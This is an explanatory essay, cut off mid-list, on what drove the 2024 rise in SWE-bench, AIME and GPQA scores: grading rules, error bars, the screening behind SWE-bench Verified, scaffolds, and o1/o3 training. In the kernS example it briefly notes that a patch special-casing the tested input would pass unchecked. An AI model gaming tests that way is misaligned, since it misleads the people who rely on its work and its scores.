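# Why AI scores on software engineering benchmarks rose so fast in 2024, and how far benchmark scores can be trusted as measures of capability

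## What the three kinds of test measure and how a score is computed

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which AI researchers use to compare systems. One of the most popular for programming is SWE-bench, a 2023 collection of real software bugs that a system must fix. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that AI systems could solve 4.4% of its problems in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. Scores in other subjects also rose steeply. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 9.3%, and its o1, previewed that September, scored 74.4%. The best result on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by 48.9 percentage points.

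Read at face value, the SWE-bench figures mean that AI went from fixing almost no bugs to fixing most of them in about a year. Whether that reading holds depends on what goes into the percentage. (The two figures do not even come from the same set of tasks: the 71.7% is a score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 after software developers had screened them.)

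### How a SWE-bench task is made and graded

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature writes an "issue", and a programmer who has a fix submits a "pull request", a proposed change that the project's maintainers may merge into the code. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept a pull request only if the maintainers had merged it, it resolved an issue, and it changed the project's test files, which suggests that the programmer had added an automatic check for the bug. They then ran the checks before and after the human fix and kept only the pull requests where at least one check went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks whose checks call a function that the human fix had introduced, since nobody could guess its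 name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks, about one for every forty pull requests collected.

The changes to test files in each surviving pull request become the hidden tests, and the remaining changes become the gold patch, the human-written reference solution. The system under test receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood just before the fix, but not the hidden tests or the gold patch. It has to return its own patch, a file that lists which lines of code to remove and which to add.

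A program does all the grading. It restores the repository to its state before the fix, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the system's patch, runs the tests and reads the log. It then checks the results against two lists. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they show whether the bug is gone. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after, so they show whether the new patch has broken something that used to work. Every test on both lists must pass, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old test scores zero. A test missing from the log counts as failed. A patch that will not apply also scores zero, even if its only fault is a formatting error that the program tried once to repair and could not. The resolve rate, the number quoted in newspapers and company announcements, is the share of tasks with a complete pass.

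Most tasks require a small change to a large codebase. Jimenez and colleagues found that in the median task, the issue is 140 words long and the human fix changes about 15 lines in a single function, in a repository of nearly 1,900 files and 400,000 lines. One test checks the bug and 51 check everything else. Finding the code to change was a good part of the difficulty for the models of 2023. Claude 2, the best of those they tried, resolved 1.96% of the tasks when a keyword search chose which files it saw, and 4.8% when the researchers gave it the files that the human fix had edited.

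OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) shows one of the plainest tasks. It comes from SymPy, a Python library for doing algebra with symbols, which has a function called `kernS` that turns a string of text into a mathematical expression. A user reported that the string `(2*x)/(x-1)` makes the function crash, because it reads a variable named `kern` before anything has given that variable a value. The issue contains little more than the three lines of code that trigger the crash and the error message. To solve the task, a system must find `kernS` among SymPy's many files, work out on which path through the function `kern` never receives a value, and change the code so that this path no longer depends on it. The hidden test adds one line:

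`assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`

On the old code the call crashes, so the test fails. On repaired code the call returns an expression, the two sides match, and the test passes. The developers who screened this task for OpenAI gave it the best mark both for the clarity of the issue and for having a test that would accept any correct solution. Many tasks fall short of this standard, and some hidden tests reject correct fixes. Even in this task, the new line checks only one input, so a patch that handled that string as a special case would also pass it. Nobody reads the code to check for this.

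### Contest problems and multiple choice

Competition mathematics has a much simpler scoring rule. A typical source is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. There are two papers a year, each with 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The grader compares the system's final number with the key and ignores the working. Blind guesses are therefore nearly always wrong, and the mark leaves no room for dispute. But a lucky or faulty argument that ends in the right number earns full credit, while a sound argument with a slip in the last line earns none. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) also points out that students sit the AIME without a calculator, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

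GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which subject experts wrote so that the answers would be hard to find with a web search. Most published scores refer to its hardest part, the "diamond" set of 198 questions. Each question has four options, so a system that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing. One that knew half the answers and guessed the rest would score 62.5%. By the same rough calculation, a score of 88% corresponds to knowing 84% of the answers. This calculation ignores the fact that a system can also use the options to rule out implausible answers or work backwards from a candidate answer. Scientists seldom have this help in their work, because their problems rarely come with four possible answers, one of which is certain to be right.

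### From a score to an ability

Psychologists, who have faced the same problem with tests of people for a century, use the word "validity" for the link between a score and a claim based on it. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If someone could pass a mathematics contest by memorizing past papers, the contest would have low construct validity as a test of reasoning, however hard the problems looked. External validity is how well a result predicts performance outside the test. A SWE-bench score has external validity to the extent that the system also fixes bugs in other code, such as a company's private code. The same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) takes this point from a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl: "One does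 not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

Contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data, threatens both kinds of validity. SWE-bench is exposed to it because its issues and their fixes were public before the benchmark was created. OpenAI warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text were probably contaminated by them.

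A benchmark can also fail through saturation, when top scores are so close to the attainable maximum that they no longer distinguish between systems. HumanEval, an older set of 164 short programming problems, was already saturated, with the best system reaching 100% according to Stanford HAI. The attainable maximum can be below 100%, because a wrong answer key or a broken hidden test makes some tasks impossible to solve honestly.

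A SWE-bench score also depends on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and files and determines when to stop. A language model only produces text, so the scaffold has to open the repository, run commands and pass the results back. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. A rise in the score therefore need not mean a better model.

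The reasoning that leads from a score to a headline starts with "the system passed these items", moves to "the system can do this kind of work", and ends at "the system is generally capable".

The score itself is nearly a bare fact, and relies only on the grader marking correctly. To conclude that a system can do "this kind of work", we also need the items to be a fair sample of the work, the test conditions to resemble those of the job, and the system to have solved the items rather than remembered them. SWE-bench samples bugs and small features from a dozen popular, well-kept Python projects, and only those for which somebody wrote both an issue and a test. These are real tasks, though they cover only one part of what programmers do. Most benchmarks are less realistic. When Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, they found that fewer than a tenth used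 complete real-world tasks.

The last step, to a claim about general capability, is the largest. General capability is what psychologists call a construct, which can't be measured directly the way height can. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that solves olympiad problems. It is reasonable to claim that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, since the two draw on overlapping techniques. Claiming that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert is a far larger leap and would need other kinds of evidence. Scores on the test should agree with scores on other tests of the same ability, and they should not simply follow something else, such as memory. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the first condition to mathematics: if the many mathematics benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning,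 their scores should converge to some degree.

People constantly make this inference about each other, often with some justification. An olympiad medallist can almost certainly do textbook algebra, and after a century of testing, psychologists know roughly which human abilities go together. Salaudeen and colleagues note that no explicit map of these relationships exists for AI systems. A model may solve an olympiad problem and fail at something every medallist finds trivial, so what we know about people is not a safe guide to models.

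A test can be useful even if nobody can say what ability it measures, as long as it predicts something people care about. If SWE-bench scores reliably predict how many hours a system saves a programming team, the team's manager can use them without defining "coding ability". But somebody has to check those predictions against the hours actually saved. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of the papers offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

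### How much of a score is chance

Even the step from "these items" to "more items of the same sort" has some slack in it, and this part is open to calculation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a system passes a share p of n questions, the standard error of its score is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

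and a range of 1.96 standard errors either way should contain the system's true pass rate on the pool about 95% of the time. For a score of 70% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, p(1 − p)/n is 0.7 × 0.3 / 500, or 0.00042. Its square root is 0.0205, and 1.96 times that is 0.04, so the range is about 4 points either way. The same arithmetic gives about 14 points for a year's AIME problems and about 4.5 for the GPQA diamond set.

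| Test | Score | Number of tasks | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% | 500 | 2.0 points | 66% to 74% |
| Two AIME papers | 80% | 30 | 7.3 points | 66% to 94% |
| GPQA diamond | 88% | 198 | 2.3 points | 83.5% to 92.5% |

Because n sits under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

The AIME row is less reliable than it looks, because the formula rests on an approximation that works well for large samples but breaks down on small ones. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) showed this in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* by generating thousands of artificial test results from known pass rates and counting how often the range contained the true rate. With 100 questions, ranges that should have contained it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The formula also fails at the extremes, giving an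 error of zero for a system that solves all 30 problems. Bowyer and colleagues recommend, among other methods, the Wilson interval, a slightly longer formula from 1927. It gives a range of roughly 63% to 90% for 24 correct answers out of 30, and 89% to 100% for a perfect score.

Comparing two systems takes more care than reading a single score, because both scores carry error. Suppose one system resolves 70% of the 500 Verified tasks and another 74%. If the results are treated as separate samples, the difference has a margin of about 5.6 points either way, so the lead could be due to chance. But both systems faced the same tasks, and Miller recommends comparing them task by task, which removes the effect of having drawn easy or hard ones. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin shrinks to about 3.9 points, and the 4-point lead just exceeds it. Readers can't make this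 comparison from leaderboards that print only the totals. The 67-point rise in SWE-bench scores is far larger than any such margin, so if those scores mislead, sampling error is not the reason.

The formula leaves out problems that are mostly more serious than those it covers. The range around 70% applies only to tasks that would have passed the same filters, because the benchmark's tasks are not a random sample of software engineering work.

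The tasks are not independent either. Of the 2,294 in the full SWE-bench, 850 come from the web framework Django and 386 from SymPy, so two projects supply more than half. Success also varies by project. Given the right files, Claude 2 resolved about 16% of the tasks from one library and 2% of those from SymPy. When tasks are clustered like this, the plain formula tends to give too narrow a range. Miller found that for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled once the calculation allowed for the shared passages. The correction for SWE-bench might be smaller or larger.

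Scores also vary between runs, because language models usually answer with some randomness and the same system can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. With one attempt per task, the formula already includes this variation, and averaging over repeated attempts reduces it. In a worked example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that ten answers per question instead of one would cut the smallest difference a test can reliably detect between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. The formula does not correct for a developer running the test several times and publishing the best result, or using a set-up that competitors did not. Stanford HAI gives the example of Google, which announced Gemini Ultra with a score on a general-knowledge test obtained through a prompting technique that other developers had not used.

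Adding more tasks would not correct errors caused by faulty marking or contamination. Hidden tests that reject correct fixes lower scores, and memorized answers raise them. If the same faults affect the whole pool of tasks, a benchmark ten times the size would have both errors too, with a narrower range of uncertainty around the score.

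## SWE-bench in 2024: changes in the test set and in the software around the models

During 2024, SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks released that August, became the most quoted version of SWE-bench, and programmers rebuilt the software that connects models to the tasks. Either change can raise a score without any improvement in the model. Stanford HAI compares a starting figure of 4.4%, which it dates to the end of 2023, with a later score on Verified, so part of the rise it reports may come from the change in tasks.

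### Where the 4.4% comes from

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), which came out before Verified existed, gives 4.8% for the same year, not 4.4%. Claude 2 scored 4.8% on the full set when researchers gave it the right files. With a keyword search instead, it scored 1.96%, which also differs from 4.4%.

A score of exactly 4.4% does appear in *UTBoost* (2025), a study of SWE-bench's hidden tests that reprints the public leaderboards of late 2024. It belongs to Claude 2 with the keyword search, and it is a score on Verified: 22 tasks out of 500. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, explain how such an old system got there. The maintainers of the leaderboard added results for earlier systems and kept the earlier dates, so that one entry on Verified bears the date April 2, 2024, four months before Verified came out. Stanford HAI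 took its chart from the same leaderboard, so its 4.4% is almost certainly this later scoring of a 2023 system. (The maintainers may have run Claude 2 again, or just counted how many of its old patches belonged to the 500 tasks. It makes little difference here.)

The headline rise from 4.4% to 71.7% includes no gain from switching to an easier test set, because both scores are on SWE-bench Verified. A rise measured from 1.96% or 4.8%, which are scores on the original set, would include that gain.

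o3's score of 71.7% can't come from a single run on all 500 tasks, because it would mean solving 358.5 of them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group's notes on its own runs of the benchmark, mentions that developers have often left out tasks that would not run reliably on their machines. OpenAI used 477 tasks for its later model GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Since 342 out of 477 rounds to 71.7%, OpenAI may have used the same reduced set for o3, though an average over several runs could also produce that score. If OpenAI did use the reduced set, counting the 23 missing tasks as failures would lower the score to 68.4%.

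Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a rise on Verified "from approximately 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025". The report calculates these percentages by dividing each year's best score by a reference value for human performance, so 100% means matching the human reference, not solving every task. In the same report's chart of raw SWE-bench scores, the highest on Verified is 76.8%, from February 2026. The 60% for 2024 is also hard to reconcile with o3's score of 71.7% in the previous year's edition. If 71.7% were 60% of the baseline, the baseline would be 119.5%, which is impossible, so the newer calculation must start from a lower 2024 score.

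### The results in order

The table lists the main results from October 2023 to the start of 2025, with one column for each set of tasks. Lite, the easier subset, dates from March 2024, so the older systems' scores on Lite and Verified were added later. A dash marks a missing score.

| Date | Model | Scaffold | Full set | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 2023 | Claude 2 | Keyword search, one reply | 1.96% | 3.0% | 4.4% |
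| Oct. 2023 | Claude 2 | None, but given the right files | 4.8% | – | – |
| March 2024 | Undisclosed | Devin | 13.86% (a quarter of the tasks) | – | – |
| Spring 2024 | GPT-4 | SWE-agent | 12.47% | 18.0% | 22.4% |
| By Aug. 2024 | GPT-4 | CodeR | – | 28.3% | – |
| By Aug. 2024 | GPT-4o | Agentless | 16% | 27.3% | 33.2% |
| Mid-2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June version) | Moatless Tools | – | 26.7% | – |
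| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | Moatless Tools | – | 38.3% | – |
| Oct. 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | Anthropic's own tools | – | – | 49.0% |
| Dec. 2024 | Undisclosed | Amazon Q Developer Agent | – | – | 55.0% |
| Dec. 20, 2024 | o3 | Not stated | – | – | 71.7% |
| By early 2025 | o1 | W&B Programmer, five attempts | – | – | 64.6% |

Devin's score comes from its maker, the start-up Cognition, which tested it on a random quarter of the full set. Nearly everything else in the table comes from the leaderboards or from the developers of the benchmark and the models.

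GPT-4o in Agentless scored 16%, 27.3% or 33.2%, depending on which set of tasks was used. OpenAI noted that on August 5, 2024, a week before it released Verified, the best score was 20% on the full set and 43% on Lite.

The final figure is also high because of a single model, o3. In the chart Stanford HAI compiled, the other entries dated December 2024 scored between 55% and 57.2%. o3 was about 14 points ahead of them, and at that time OpenAI had released it only to researchers for safety testing.

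It is hard to work out why the scores rose because anyone could submit a result without explaining how the system worked. Martinez and Franch searched papers, blogs and LinkedIn posts for descriptions of 178 entries on the Lite and Verified leaderboards, but found none for a few of them. For some systems, enough is known about the test set and the scaffold to see how much each contributed.

### How OpenAI made Verified

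OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its safety evaluations to measure how well models can work without supervision, but its testers found tasks that looked nearly impossible. In one, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting and asks, "Is there anything I am missing?" The hidden test requires the function to warn, in one exact wording, that the setting will be removed in a later version. The project's programmers chose that wording while discussing the fix, but the system under test never sees that discussion. A system that made the setting work without issuing this warning would fail.

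To find such tasks, OpenAI recruited 93 software developers with experience in Python. Each first had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled by hand. The developers then screened 1,699 tasks chosen at random from the full 2,294, and three of them reviewed each task separately. They judged whether the issue was too vague to show what a solution should do, and whether the tests for the bug would reject valid solutions. They scored each problem from 0 to 3, and a 2 or 3 on either meant that the task should be removed. They also estimated how long the fix would take and could report any other major problem.

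A serious objection from one of the three reviewers was enough to remove a task. By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had too vague an issue and 61.1% had unfair tests. In all, 68.3% failed the screening, so at least 31% must have had both faults.

OpenAI conceded that this filter was probably too strict. If three developers each wrongly object to one sound task in ten, and their errors are independent, together they will reject about 27% of the sound tasks. OpenAI accepted such losses to be confident in the roughly 540 tasks that remained. From these it selected 500, keeping as many as it could of the tasks that would take more than an hour and choosing the rest at random.

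The grading software changed as well. In the original set-up, tests could fail because a library did not install, regardless of the patch. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators built a new version that runs each task inside a container, a sealed environment with the right versions of everything the project needs.

### Why GPT-4o's score doubled

OpenAI ran GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified with several openly available scaffolds. GPT-4o with Agentless, the best of them, scored 33.2% on Verified and 16% on the full test set.

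Because Verified is part of the full set, one can estimate how GPT-4o did on the tasks the developers rejected. About 31.7% of the full set would pass the screening. If GPT-4o solves 33.2% of those tasks, they contribute 10.5 percentage points to its overall score of 16%. The other 5.5 points must come from the rejected 68.3%, so it solved about 8% of them. The rejected tasks were therefore far harder to pass, but some were possible, as one would expect if the screening was too strict.

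Verified has a smaller share of long tasks than the original test set, which helped raise scores but can't explain a doubling. The developers estimated that 22.2% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with 45 of the 500 tasks in Verified, or 9%. In the extreme case where GPT-4o solves none of the long tasks, it must solve 20.6% of the shorter ones to score 16% on the full set. At that rate, it would score 18.7% on a set where 91% of the tasks are short, as in Verified.

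OpenAI made a more general argument, which also covers shifts among the shorter tasks. It sorted the tasks into bands by estimated time and compared the scores within each band. A change in the mix of easy and hard tasks changes the total score but not the score within each band. For example, a system that solves 30% of short tasks and 5% of long ones will score 17.5% on an even mix and 25% on a mix with four short tasks for every long one. According to OpenAI, the move from the full set to Lite fit this pattern. In the move to Verified, the scaffolds' average score also rose within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which contain most of the tasks.

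This is good evidence that the screening did more than select quick fixes. It is weaker evidence that the removed tasks were all broken, because time is only one kind of difficulty, and the developers estimated it assuming the task had no defects. Two ten-minute fixes fall in the same time band even if one is harder because its description is vague. Removing vague issues may make the test fairer, but programmers often receive such issues and have to find out what the user meant, and Verified largely omits this part of the job. It is a better measure than the full set of whether a system can fix a well-described bug, but probably a worse measure of whether it can handle whatever users report.

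### What a scaffold does

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses "agent" to mean a model together with its scaffold. The scaffold repeatedly turns the model's output into actions and puts the results into the next prompt.

In the keyword-search set-up of 2023, a program compared the words of the issue with the files in the repository and pasted the best matches into one long prompt, and the model replied with a patch. If the search had picked the wrong files, the model could not open others. It also could not run code, so it could not check whether its patch crashed.

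With a fuller scaffold, work on the `kernS` bug in SymPy might go like this:

1. The model asks for a search for `kernS`, and the scaffold runs it and returns the file and line number.
2. The model reads the function, then writes a short script containing the user's string. The scaffold runs the script, and the error message goes into the next prompt.
3. The model edits the function and runs the script again. If it still crashes, the model reads the new error and tries another edit.
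4. The model runs the tests that are already in the repository, to check that nothing else has broken. (Only the tests that came with the human fix are hidden.)
5. The scaffold turns the edits into a patch and submits it.

A wrong guess in the second or third step costs some time. In the keyword-search set-up it would have cost the task.

Scaffolds differ in how much control they give the model over the next step. In SWE-agent, which the SWE-bench team released in the spring of 2024, the model has commands for searching, viewing and editing files and for running programs. It chooses each command after seeing the result of the last one, until it decides to submit. Agentless, from the University of Illinois, follows a procedure that its programmers fixed in advance, so the model can't choose to look at another file or run another test. The model narrows down the location of the bug from files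 to functions to lines, and then writes several candidate patches. Ordinary software discards candidates that break existing tests and chooses among the rest.

GPT-4o did better with the fixed procedure. It scored 23.2% on Verified in SWE-agent, 33.2% in Agentless and 38.8% in a later version, Agentless 1.5. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not show this advantage. *UTBoost* lists 50.8% for that model in Agentless 1.5 and 53.0% in OpenHands, a scaffold that leaves the decisions to the model. The model scored 49.0% in Anthropic's own simple set-up, which has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The differences between these three scores could be chance on 500 tasks. One possible explanation for the change between models is that GPT-4o often chose its next step badly and the newer Claude did so less, but scores alone cannot confirm this. Martinez and Franch,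 whose data run to July 2025, found no single design that was consistently the best.

The largest scaffold effect recorded in this period was GPT-4's rise on Lite from 2.7% to 28.3%. The model solved 8 of the 300 tasks with the keyword search, 54 in SWE-agent, and 85 in CodeR, which divides the work among several copies of the model with different roles. All three results used the same version of GPT-4, from November 2023. OpenAI concluded from this that developers have to keep testing a model for dangerous abilities after its release, because a single test beforehand may underestimate them if somebody later builds a better scaffold.

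Some scaffolds also make several attempts at a task and submit one of them. Suppose that a system has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of five attempts is correct is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. But the benchmark accepts one patch per task, and a system that picks one of its five at random still has only a 30% chance of submitting a correct one. The gain depends on recognizing a correct patch without seeing the hidden tests. Real attempts also tend to fail on the same tasks, so the chance that at least one is correct is lower than 83%.

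The o1 entry at 64.6% belongs to this type. It made five attempts at each task and compared them before submitting one. AgentScope shows how much selection can add when the model stays much the same. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to make several attempts and a second model, trained to judge patches, to choose among them. By February 2025 it had reached 63.4%, some 14 points more than Anthropic's simple set-up scored in October 2024, and Martinez and Franch found no better entry that relied on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These systems use more computation per task than a system that tries once, so the scores are not directly comparable.

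### The changes on one scale

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing these effects. A system that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled the number of bugs it fixes, while one that goes from 50% to 52% has barely moved. Statisticians often use log-odds instead. For a score p, written as a fraction, the log-odds are

ln( p / (1 − p) )

For a score of 4.4%, the odds of solving a task are 0.044/0.956, or 0.046, and their natural logarithm is −3.08. For 71.7%, the odds are 0.717/0.283, or 2.53, and the logarithm is 0.93. Each increase of 1 in the logarithm multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the rise of about 4.0 means the odds went up by a factor of 55.

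| Change | From | To | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 with keyword search to o3, on Verified | 4.4% | 71.7% | 4.0 |
| Full set to Verified, for GPT-4o in Agentless | 16% | 33.2% | 1.0 |
| Keyword search to CodeR, for GPT-4 on Lite | 2.7% | 28.3% | 2.7 |

Subtracting 1.0 for the test set and 2.7 for the scaffold from 4.0 leaves only 0.3 for better models, though this calculation may be misleading.

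The 1.0 log-odds gain from moving to Verified should not be subtracted from the rise from 4.4% to 71.7%, because both scores are on Verified. It could be subtracted from the rise measured from Claude 2's 1.96% on the full set, which is 4.8 in log-odds. A fixed deduction might be reasonable there, since the effect of the test set looks fairly steady in log-odds. Moving to Verified raised Claude 2 with the keyword search by 0.8, GPT-4 in SWE-agent by 0.7, and GPT-4o in Agentless by 1.0. In percentage points, these gains range from 2.4 to 17.2.

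The effect of the scaffold is much less consistent. The 2.7 figure comes from Lite, and the lower of the two scores behind it is based on only eight solved tasks, which gives it a margin of error of about 0.7 either way by the usual approximation. More importantly, the effect depends on the model. The leaderboard has Verified scores for two models in both the keyword-search set-up and SWE-agent. GPT-4 went from 2.8% to 22.4%, a rise of 2.3 in log-odds, while Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from March 2024, went from 7.0% to 18.2%, a rise of 1.1, about half as much on the same tasks and scaffolds.

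When two causes interact like this, the share of the increase credited to each depends on the order in which one imagines them happening. The scores that *UTBoost* reprints, together with o3's, give at least two ways to go from 4.4% to 71.7% on Verified in small steps. Each step changes either the model or the scaffold, except the last, which changes both.

| Step | By way of Claude 3 Opus | By way of GPT-4 |
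|---|---|---|
| New model, still with keyword search | 4.4% to 7.0% (+0.5) | 4.4% to 2.8% (−0.5) |
| SWE-agent in place of keyword search | 7.0% to 18.2% (+1.1) | 2.8% to 22.4% (+2.3) |
| GPT-4o in place of that model | 18.2% to 23.2% (+0.3) | 22.4% to 23.2% (+0.0) |
| Agentless 1.5 in place of SWE-agent | 23.2% to 38.8% (+0.7) | 23.2% to 38.8% (+0.7) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) in place of GPT-4o | 38.8% to 50.8% (+0.5) | 38.8% to 50.8% (+0.5) |
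| o3 and its unknown scaffold | 50.8% to 71.7% (+0.9) | 50.8% to 71.7% (+0.9) |

In the calculation that goes through Claude 3 Opus, changes of model account for 1.3 of the rise and changes of scaffold for 1.8. In the one that goes through GPT-4, the models account for 0.1 and the scaffolds for 3.0. Neither calculation is more correct. GPT-4 did worse than Claude 2 in the keyword-search set-up, then did well once it could search and run code. It already had the ability to use tools, but this only showed in SWE-agent, so the second calculation counts all of it as SWE-agent's contribution.

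There is no single answer to how much of the rise came from scaffolds, but some narrower claims hold. No entry that used keyword search on the late-2024 leaderboard scored above 7.0% on Verified, so better models without better scaffolds would not have produced the headline figure, at least for the models whose scores are known. The model also mattered within a given scaffold. In Agentless 1.5, replacing GPT-4o with the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 12 points. In Moatless Tools, replacing the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the October one added almost as many on Lite, though the scaffold may also have changed a little between the two runs. This method does not explain the last step, worth 0.9. o3 was a new kind of model, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, but Stanford HAI does not say what scaffold it ran in or how many attempts it made.

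Later results suggest a larger role for the models themselves. To compare models on equal terms, the SWE-bench team now runs them in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately plain scaffold that offers a command line and a simple loop. In July 2025 the SWE-bench website announced a score of 65% on Verified with this scaffold, which was then about 100 lines of Python. This was slightly higher than the o1 system's score with five attempts per task. The 76.8% score from February 2026 also came from mini-SWE-agent, but from a second version whose results are not strictly comparable with those of the first. By September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent on *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard run by the testing company Vals AI. The rise from 65% to 97% therefore did not come from an elaborate scaffold. Much of the software that programmers had built around the models in 2024,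 such as fixed procedures for finding the right file, seems to have made up for things that the models could not yet do reliably by themselves.

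## OpenAI's o1 and o3: reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. It previewed o1 in September 2024 and o3 that December, and o3 ended the year with the best published scores on AIME (mathematics), GPQA (science) and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering). Gains in all three fields are consistent with a general improvement in ability. But this kind of training works best on tasks that a computer can grade, and benchmarks consist of such tasks, so the gains may also reflect a close fit between the training and the tests.

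### The scores and their conditions

A model's score depends on how many answers it may give to each question. For several tests, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists both the average score for a single answer and the score when the most common of 64 answers is used. For the AIME, OpenAI also had o1 write 1,000 answers to each problem and trained a scoring program to rank them.

| Model | Condition | SWE-bench Verified | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
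|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Single answer | 38.8% | 9.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o | Vote over 64 answers | – | 13.4% | 56.1% |
| o1-preview | Single answer | 41.3% | 44.6% | 73.3% |
| o1-preview | Vote over 64 answers | – | 56.7% | 78.3% |
| o1, September 2024 | Single answer | – | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| o1, September 2024 | Vote over 64 answers | – | 83.3% | 78.0% |
| o1, September 2024 | Best-ranked of 1,000 answers | – | 93% | – |
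| o1, December 5, 2024 | Single answer, averaged over five tries | 40.9% | – | – |
| o1, December 17, 2024 | Single answer | 48.9% | 79.2% | 75.7% |
| o3, previewed December 2024 | Not stated | 71.7% | 96.7% | 87.7% |
| o3, released April 2025 | High reasoning effort; tools allowed on the AIME | 69.1% | 95.2% | 83.3% |

The SWE-bench scores for o1-preview and the first December version of o1 come from OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024). OpenAI ran both models in the Agentless scaffold because o1 could not yet run code or edit files itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, takes the scores of the December 17 version from OpenAI's reports. It is unclear how much of the rise from 40.9% to 48.9% came from the model rather than the set-up.

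The figures for the o3 preview appear in Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models*, a news report on OpenAI's presentation. The programmer Simon Willison, who blogged the presentation live, noted that OpenAI's charts compared o3 with o1 scores of 83.3% and 78.0%. Those o1 scores come from a vote among 64 answers, so o3's probably do too. The 96.7% reported for o3 is also exactly 29 problems out of 30, which would be a coincidence in an average over many single answers. If o3's score does come from a vote, comparing it with o1's single-answer score of 74.4% exaggerates the progress between them.

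According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024), OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked. The amount of computation it used is public for only one test, the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. In a statement reprinted by Willison (2024), François Chollet, who created the puzzles, said o3 had trained on the public practice puzzles and scored 75.7% on a partly private set. With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%.

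The o3 that OpenAI (2025) released in April scored slightly lower than the preview. The technology site Beebom reported its score of 69.1% on SWE-bench Verified, and the other two scores are in a chart that OpenAI published with a later model. The differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, though OpenAI may have allowed the preview more computation per question. OpenAI ran the released model without a custom scaffold and on a reduced set of 477 SWE-bench tasks. Counting the omitted tasks as failures would lower the score to 65.9%.

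At first, scores on the three tests rose by very different amounts. From GPT-4o to the last version of o1, the single-answer score rose by 3.6 in log-odds on the AIME, by 1.1 on GPQA and by only 0.4 on SWE-bench Verified. The larger gain on SWE-bench came with o3, which added another 1.0. The 0.4 may be a slight underestimate, since GPT-4o's 38.8% comes from a version of Agentless that chose among several candidate patches. Even so, what o1 had learned helped far more with contest mathematics than with repairing software.

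### How a model learns from checkable answers

OpenAI has disclosed little about the training except that it used "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought" (OpenAI, 2025). DeepSeek described in detail how it trained its model R1, which scored 79.8% on the AIME, 71.5% on GPQA Diamond and 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, close to o1 on all three. R1 is the best public guide to how a model like o1 can be trained, although similar scores do not prove that the two companies used similar methods.

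DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model that had only learned to predict text. It then trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, entirely by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. One round of this training goes as follows:

1. The program picks 32 questions, and the model writes 16 answers to each, with its reasoning. The answers differ because the model chooses its words with some randomness.
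2. An automatic check marks the final answers. For a mathematics problem it compares the result with the key, and for a programming problem it runs the code on test cases.
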